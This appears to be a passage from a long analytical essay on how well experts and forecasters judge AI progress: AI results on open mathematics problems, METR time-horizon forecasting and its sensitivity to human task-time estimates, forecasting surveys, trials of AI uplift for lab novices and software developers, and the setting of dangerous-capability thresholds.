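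Epoch AI built its set of open problems partly to provide such a "denominator". It fixes the list in advance and runs the leading models four times on each problem. Outside solvers are harder to account for, because anyone can try any problem for as long as they like. Epoch also stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website in June 2026.

### Fame and the Riemann hypothesis

Another way to set the list is to rank problems by how much mathematicians write about them. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted mentions in the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers and found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The last column below divides Binder's counts by the number of problems in each band.

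| Rank | Resolved per year, 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Share of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0% | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 1.0% | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 1.1% | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 1.3% | 63 | 32% |

There is no sign that more famous problems were less likely to be solved. Of the 30 most famous, 30% were solved, compared with 32% of the other 270. But the older figures show just as little difference, which suggests that fame was never much of a guide to which problem people would solve next. Mathematicians write about a problem partly because it is hard, but also because it is connected to other things and partial progress is possible.

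Binder notes that AI's five successes in the top ten may reflect luck or extra effort on the most famous problems. The cost estimates are consistent with extra effort. Binder estimates that finding a solution cost about $110 on average for nine solved problems with usable data, and $2.7 million for a problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. These figures are very uncertain because the companies release little information, but no plausible error would explain a gap that large. Famous problems may still be harder for AI in that they cost far more to solve. An expert who had predicted only whether AI would solve them, and not at what budget, would have missed this difference.

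The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest single case against using a problem's fame to predict whether AI will solve it. Levent Alpöge and internal versions of Claude proved it on 20 November 2026, after it had been open for 167 years. Binder calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It had motivated whole subfields and resisted many attempts to prove it, so it was not neglected.

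One proof can't show that expert ratings are useless. Mathematicians would have ranked the Riemann hypothesis among the hardest open problems, and AI did prove many lesser results first. Experts were also partly right about how it was connected to related problems. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". AI did prove this weaker statement alone, but the full hypothesis followed 45 days later. The experts did misjudge how far off both results were.

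### What mathematicians expected AI to solve first

Besides using ratings, mathematicians had ideas about what kind of problem would be easy for AI, and by the end of 2026 there were enough results to test some of those ideas.

The first idea, that AI would solve obscure problems people had neglected, described its results well for a while. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, forgotten until the website popularised them, and solvable by simple variations on well-known techniques. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had hoped that modern mathematics generally would do something like this, leaving only "a core of interesting, difficult problems" on the website. The 68 problems were an attempt to identify that core. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of their calibre before August, but a quarter of the 68 had been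 solved by the end of October. Neglect explains many of the early successes, but it doesn't explain these, and it certainly doesn't explain the Riemann hypothesis.

A second idea was that AI would be best at counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a conjecture, so a machine can keep guessing until it finds one, whereas a proof has to cover every case. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, published in July 2026, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, predicted that AI would prove at least one "genuinely dramatic" result within a year. But for at least that year, Romik expected any breakthrough proofs to be fairly short and to "skew heavily" towards counterexamples and rare objects.

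Within months, the first part came true and the second proved wrong. The quasi-Riemann paper, from October, is 199 pages long and proves a general statement. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of the problems people had resolved over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both groups. Binder's count isn't independent of OpenAI's, because the six months it covers include OpenAI's release.

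They also count only successes. To know whether AI is better at refuting false conjectures than at proving true ones, we would need to know how many of the conjectures it tried were false. Binder's comparison with people partly avoids this problem, because AI and people were working on similar problems, and it doesn't support the idea that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples.

Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, had already pointed out in August that models could find proofs of difficult statements too. One of the results that prompted the post was a theorem that Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see in his lifetime. It was in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in large structures. Gowers also doubted that AI was better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because if it were, its speed would have produced "much more of a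 flood of results". OpenAI released its 372 results eight weeks later. The model failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, so the results don't refute Gowers, but they show how quickly an argument based on what AI hasn't yet done can weaken.

Press coverage made the counterexample idea look stronger than it was. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* is accurate enough about the results that were widely quoted that summer. But counterexamples are quoted more because they are easy to state and quick to check, so a specialist who follows AI through the news will see a disproportionate number of them.

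The idea that AI solves problems by recombining known techniques has held up best. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (May 2026) described the systems as "mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature. Bloom wrote much the same in July, but added that AI often used these techniques in creative and unexpected ways. The quasi-Riemann proof largely fits too, although according to Leech and colleagues it also includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

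This idea, however, is nearly useless for predicting which problems AI will solve. An expert would have to judge whether some combination of existing techniques is enough to solve an open problem, and an expert who could see that combination would usually have solved the problem already. Epoch says that nobody can know in advance which of its open problems need new theory, and Litt thinks that many of them "can only really be evaluated in retrospect". Bloom chose problems for Epoch's set that had a reasonable probability of being beyond current techniques, but warned that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem until somebody found a surprisingly simple proof.

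## Can difficulty judgements anchor forecasts of AI progress?

Open problems are unusually hard to judge, but experts can at least estimate how long more ordinary work would take a person. Forecasters use these estimates to predict when AI will be able to do the work. As long as AI improves quickly, even a large error about the length of one task moves the predicted date by only months. Errors that grow with the length of the task affect forecasts more, because they make progress look faster or slower than it is, and experts have mostly had to guess how long the longest tasks take.

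### From difficulty to a date

To predict when AI will solve a problem from difficulty judgements, a forecaster rates how hard some tasks are, estimates the highest difficulty AI can manage now, projects how fast that level will rise, and works out when it will reach the difficulty of the problem in question.

Measuring difficulty as the time a skilled person needs lets the forecaster express AI's ability in the same unit. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, AI will have an even chance at a task of L hours after

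t = d × log2(L / h)

months. Suppose h is 10 hours, d is 3.6 months and the task would take a person 160 hours. The horizon has to double four times, which takes 14.4 months. If the expert was wrong and the task would really take 640 hours, the horizon needs two more doublings and the date moves back by 7.2 months. In general, misjudging a task's length by a factor of m moves the date by d × log2(m).

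| Error in the task's length | Shift if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Shift if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |

Both doubling times come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven months, and its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives 3.6 months.

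Misjudging the present horizon has the same effect as misjudging the task's length, since only the ratio between them matters. An error in the doubling time is worse, because it applies to every doubling still to come. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked through an example starting from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a month of human work, or 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. The date would slip by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, and by 4.8 years if each doubling took twice as long.

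The formula also gives the date when AI would have a 50% chance of success, which is too low for most purposes. In METR's data, the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. If it is five times shorter and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI would reach 80% about eight months after it reached 50%.

### How METR builds the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks, in more than 800 sessions totalling 2,529 hours. For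 each task, METR then took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts (for times of one hour and four hours, two hours).

AI models attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this formula to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model from earlier, with the logarithm of t in place of difficulty.

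How long people take on METR's tasks explains about 80% of the variation between tasks in how often the models succeed. That corresponds to a correlation of about .9, compared with a typical .6 for Angoff panels. But METR's longest task takes people more than 100,000 times as long as its shortest, and such a wide range inflates the correlation.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well human time predicts difficulty for AI within parts of that range. They reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models, fitting the best rising curve instead of assuming a straight line. Human time predicted difficulty well overall but barely at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. An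 expert who mistook a 3-minute task for a 30-minute one would have moved the forecast by 23 months at the old doubling time, even though the two were about equally hard for AI. Nobody knows the curve's shape beyond about 30 hours, where forecasters now want to use it.

A model's horizon is also of little use for predicting which tasks it will solve. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if only task length and general ability mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. So a model with a one-hour horizon nearly always solves some one-hour tasks and nearly always fails others, rather than having even odds on each. A forecaster can't tell from the tasks' length which ones it will solve.

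Some of the difference comes from what Kwa and colleagues call messiness, such as unclear feedback or having to coordinate with others in real time. They scored tasks on 16 such features and found that each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8%, after adjusting for task length. None of their tasks scored above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. But success rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, which suggests that messiness delays AI's success without preventing it.

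### Measured times and estimated times

In the original study, researchers had to estimate the human time for only 21 tasks, using informal trial runs and the times of similar tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an enlarged version of the test, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the times for 29% of all 228 tasks. These estimates matter more now because the leading models' horizons are long enough to depend mainly on them.

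*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend without changing its slope.

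METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, an error that would change the slope and that ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose the horizon really rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 14.4 months, which is four doublings at 3.6 months each. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks were unusually good and finished them in 8 hours, the data would show only three doublings at 4.8 months each, and progress would look slower than it was.

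The choice of tasks has already changed the slope. When METR moved to the enlarged task set, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, which brings the forecast date forward by about nine months over eight doublings. Statistical choices matter less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which shifts the forecast date by about a month.

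A forecaster also has to know whose working time an estimate describes. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix five issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. So a forecaster who enters a maintainer's accurate estimate of 20 minutes into the formula will expect AI to succeed 8 to 15 months too early. Five issues are too few to establish the size of the gap, but its direction makes sense because maintainers already know the code, while contractors and AI models start without that knowledge.

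*WeirdML Time Horizons* used language models to estimate how long humans would take on a set of machine-learning tasks different from METR's. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure of about 12 hours, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 at 24 minutes, seven times METR's figure of about 3.5 minutes. Because the tasks differ, the estimated human times may not be the cause of these gaps. The doubling times are still close, at 4.8 months for WeirdML and about 4.3 months (131 days) for METR.

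The horizons seem to be much shorter on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons, extrapolated from scores on other tests, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, those on real work are about a year and a half behind the extrapolations. Naam argues that the lag will be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

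For some work the first step of the inference fails, because people can't easily agree on what counts as success. METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR saw improvement over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from those grades.

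### Labels in place of a clock

Nearly all the times in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 small software problems from real projects, are estimates. OpenAI had professional developers sort the problems by how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code, using four brackets from under 15 minutes to over four hours. They put only three problems in the top bracket, so the labels can't anchor a forecast about work that takes days.

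Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from these labels and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. Starting from a one-hour horizon, a forecaster would expect AI to manage a month of human work in 1.4 years using the 70-day figure, or 2.9 years using the 143-day figure.

The likely cause is an uneven error in the labels. When METR's contractors did some of the problems, they took longer than the developers had estimated, and the underestimate was worst for the easiest problems. If problems labelled 5 minutes take 20, and those labelled 80 minutes do take 80, a horizon that rises from the easier group to the harder one has doubled twice. Measured by the labels, it has doubled four times, so the estimated doubling time is half the true one. This error can occur even if the developers ranked every problem correctly by difficulty.

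The maintainer's advantage may also contribute to the gap, since the labels describe someone who already knows the project. It isn't clear how much each factor explains, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

Some forecasts of AI progress made without a formula are now old enough to check. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Its later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall and much more accurate than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress.

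The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

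The experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so their knowledge seems to have helped on AI, although not enough. The four results are not fully independent evidence, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Anyone who underestimated that improvement in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four.

The institute's "domain experts" were specialists in long-term risks, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Few of them had probably spent much time on competition mathematics, so the Olympiad figure doesn't show what an Olympiad coach would have predicted.

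### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the best scores AI would reach by the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table shows the median forecasts and the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80% if the respondents were calibrated.

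| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

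Some benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. RE-Bench uses its own scale, on which 1 is the score human specialists achieved on the same tasks.

This is a far better record than the tournament's. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. The intervals averaged 81%. However, only about 130 to 150 people gave a usable interval for each test, and five results are a small sample for judging calibration. Forecasting one year ahead is also easier than forecasting three years ahead.

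The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the combined forecast was within a percentage point of the result.

The review's author, who knew FrontierMath well, forecast AI's score from the test's difficulty tiers and missed by more than the median forecast of 421 mostly less informed people. Three-quarters of the problems were below research level, so a model that could solve most of those ought to score nearly 75%. In May 2025 the author thought the score would clearly pass 50% and that 75% was not an unreasonable forecast. In hindsight, the author blames the tiers, which didn't cleanly separate what AI could and couldn't solve, and an overreaction to o3's sudden jump.

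### Reasoning from hardness

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, where the group did worst, Epoch AI guesses that many people cited the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Judging professional-level security competitions "quite hard" for people doesn't translate into any particular percentage. Under the item response model, the median forecast of 62% implied only about half the gain in ability that took place. Some respondents also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny, which would lower a forecast for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

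The cautious forecasters on OSWorld argued that its tasks require a model to understand what is on a screen, which language models were bad at. They were right about the weakness, but a model can do much of OSWorld by typing commands, without looking at the screen. As with FrontierMath's shortcuts, the forecasters had rated the difficulty of a method that the AI didn't need to use.

The RE-Bench forecasters who came closest relied more on past rates of improvement. Those who expected less than 0.9 gave few substantial reasons, while others forecast more than 1.82, which is higher than the estimated maximum for the test.

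People who argued that a test was easy for AI could also be wrong. Those who predicted too high a score on SWE-bench Verified said that coding suited the new reasoning models, that companies were training specifically for this test, and that scores rise fastest in the middle of their range. Epoch AI finds these arguments broadly correct and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%, given that 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model. Nobody has scored the respondents by type of argument, so the case against forecasting from difficulty is based on one reader's impression of a few dozen comments.

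The survey also doesn't show what specialists in the tested fields would have predicted. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who followed the field closely and expected fast progress, which was a good starting point for forecasting in 2025. Security professionals might have been better at predicting which Cybench tasks AI would solve, or they might have been even more impressed by how hard the tasks were.

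### Longer forecasts by experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly surveys several hundred specialists about AI. In 2025 the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so its proof in November 2026 met that condition 14 years before the deadline.

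The experts gave this event a 60% chance of happening within 15 years, and it happened within the first year and a half. They did well on whether it would happen, but the date is harder to reconcile with their forecast. If the chance were the same every year, their forecast would imply about a 9% chance of success in that first year and a half, and anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put it lower. Many of the panel's other questions run to 2030 or 2040, so it will be some time before anyone can say whether this surprise was typical.

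Even a forecaster who works with time horizons every day can have trouble telling whether a forecast has failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who now works at METR, raised that to 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra concluded that 24 was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. In November, METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, using a new and harder set of tasks. That is close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned, but the 100-hour guess was for tasks like those in the old set, which had become too easy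 to test that guess.

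## Do experts also misjudge how much AI helps people?

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI test scores. But experts asked in 2025 how much AI would help people with a task overestimated the benefit. They expected novices with AI to do far better in a biology laboratory than they did, and they expected AI to save experienced software developers time when it slowed them down. Both results describe the AI of 2025. By late 2026, AI seemed to be helping some technical workers a great deal, and the size of the effect surprised at least one group of forecasters.

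### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks they worked on basic laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. Biosecurity specialists wanted to know the result because three core tasks covered skills relevant to making a virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

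Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict both percentages. The medians below come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
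| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The remaining 30 were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. With groups this small, the differences are not statistically significant, though the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of resampled versions of the data.

Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted 27% and the observed 5.2%. If each novice with AI had a 27% chance of success, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about one time in a million. At the 16% that superforecasters predicted, this would happen about one time in 300.

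The comparison between the two groups of novices is much less certain because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices with AI would succeed, but the trial can't rule out that AI doubled their chances, as the superforecasters expected.

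The virologists' median forecasts were the least accurate on both percentages, yet they implied the smallest relative benefit from AI. The ratio of two medians may not match what any one virologist believed. Their largest mistake seems to have been overestimating novices, since they expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share.

The people who designed the trial made a similar mistake. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but Hong and colleagues say the work was considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. One core task, cell culture, was easier than expected. It supposedly depends on skills people learn from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group completed it.

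AI looks more helpful on finer measures of progress. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a statistical model that pools all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task is about 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers fitted this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

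*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with only ten novices. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still put at least three of the four successes in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

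### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices much more in a study published the same month as Active Site's. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices limited to the internet and over 17% for those with AI, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The researchers report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

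On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, novices with AI outscored experts without it, by 28% to 22%. The main exception to the pattern of AI helping novices was a virology design task, on which they scored about the same with and without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so AI couldn't help by finding it.

Both studies used mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference in the AI probably doesn't explain the contrast. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. The novices' tasks were very different, however. The computer tasks required answers, which the AI could supply, and about four-fifths of the participants with AI got direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, participants had to turn advice into physical work and notice when it was going wrong.

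The laboratory trial also counted only people who completed all three core tasks, so one hard task could hide the help AI gave with the others. According to Active Site, 69% of the group with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of the group without. But only 16% of the AI group completed the hardest core task, compared with 18% of the group without. The AI group's total therefore could not exceed 16%, however much AI helped with the other two tasks, while the median forecaster expected 27%.

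Zhang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Active Site's. It also can't show whether experts overestimate uplift on computer tasks, because the study includes no expert forecasts to compare it with. The participants themselves were overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they averaged about 45% with AI and 35% without it.

### Experienced software developers

The best-known overestimate of how much AI helps comes from a METR trial with experienced software developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's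 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. The researchers also asked 34 economists, who predicted a 39% cut, and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted 38%. These two groups had a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for an accurate forecast. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without, about as well as a typical Angoff panel ranks exam items. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times overall, and they still hadn't noticed their mistake at the end of the study, when they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

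It is unclear how far the result applies to other developers. The developers in the study knew their projects unusually well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, repeat trials could plausibly find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, the forecasters were wrong about these 16 people but may not have been wrong about developers in general.

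### How the picture changed in 2026

METR began a second trial with newer AI in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

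The original group's 24% forecast was badly wrong when they made it, but it may have been nearly right a year later, when the figure for returning developers was 18%.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them have risen faster than the gains METR has measured. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the true gains are this large, partly because developers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

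The newest experiment, METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), no longer has a group without AI, so it measures only how much more one model helps than another. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

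METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

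In 2026, AI helped more than expected. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect unusually fast progress, called the acceleration "very unexpected". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their forecasts of fully automated AI research to 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The 2025 and 2026 forecasts aren't directly comparable, because a company's pace of research is a different quantity from the time one developer saves. But an expert who learned from the 2025 trials to expect little from AI could have underestimated it in 2026.

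### Why the 2025 forecasts were too high

DellaVigna and Vivalt, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that forecasters on average overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies, so part of the error may have nothing to do with AI. The economists and machine-learning experts in the developer trial fit this pattern. This tendency can't explain why the virologists expected so many novices to succeed without AI, since those novices received no treatment. It also doesn't explain why the developers still believed in a 20% saving after they had finished the work.

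Experts may also think about the part of a job that AI does well and forget the rest. Screen recordings from the developer trial showed that people with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In a larger study, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Someone who forecast releases from the increase in coding would have greatly overestimated them.

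A third possibility is that experts judge AI by the best answers it can give, and overlook that a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so a virologist could reasonably have thought that giving a novice o3 was like giving them an expert to consult. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices who could use AI scored 25%. The laboratory participants who had AI seem to have discovered this problem by using it. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that it was helping, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

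The developers had just as much chance to learn from experience but didn't. Learning was probably harder for them because nobody doing a task with AI can see how long it would have taken without AI, whereas a failed experiment is obvious.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it had often given incorrect advice, so poor use of good advice only partly explains the laboratory result. The paper also found that 2026 models advise more accurately. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, adds that such trials may understate what AI can do outside them, since people need time to learn to use new models and build tools around them.

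The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey cut their expectations sharply after learning the results. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts could be too low if bad advice was one of the main obstacles in 2025.

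## Can expert judgement set dangerous-capability thresholds?

In 2025, experts underestimated how well AI would score on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. An AI developer that wants to know when its models become dangerous has to judge both correctly, because it must decide which test results should worry it and have safeguards ready before a model achieves them.

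Specialists are probably the only people who can say which abilities would make a given harm more likely. But they have a poor record of predicting when AI will gain those abilities, and nobody can check their estimates of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model reaches a given test score. Developers can reasonably use a threshold based on expert judgement to decide when to investigate or take precautions, even though it can't mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

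### How a threshold is made

Making a threshold takes about six steps, each with a counterpart in setting an exam's pass mark.

| Step | Medical exam | AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a harm | Unsafe doctors | An epidemic that somebody causes on purpose |
| Choose the abilities that matter | What a new doctor must know | Skills whose scarcity now prevents most attacks |
| Build a proxy test | Exam items | Troubleshooting questions, trials with novices |
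| Find a reference group | Borderline candidates, mostly imagined | Specialists who take the same test |
| Pick a cut score | The sum of the judges' estimates | For example, the average specialist's score |
| Attach a consequence | The candidate can't practise | The developer adds safeguards |

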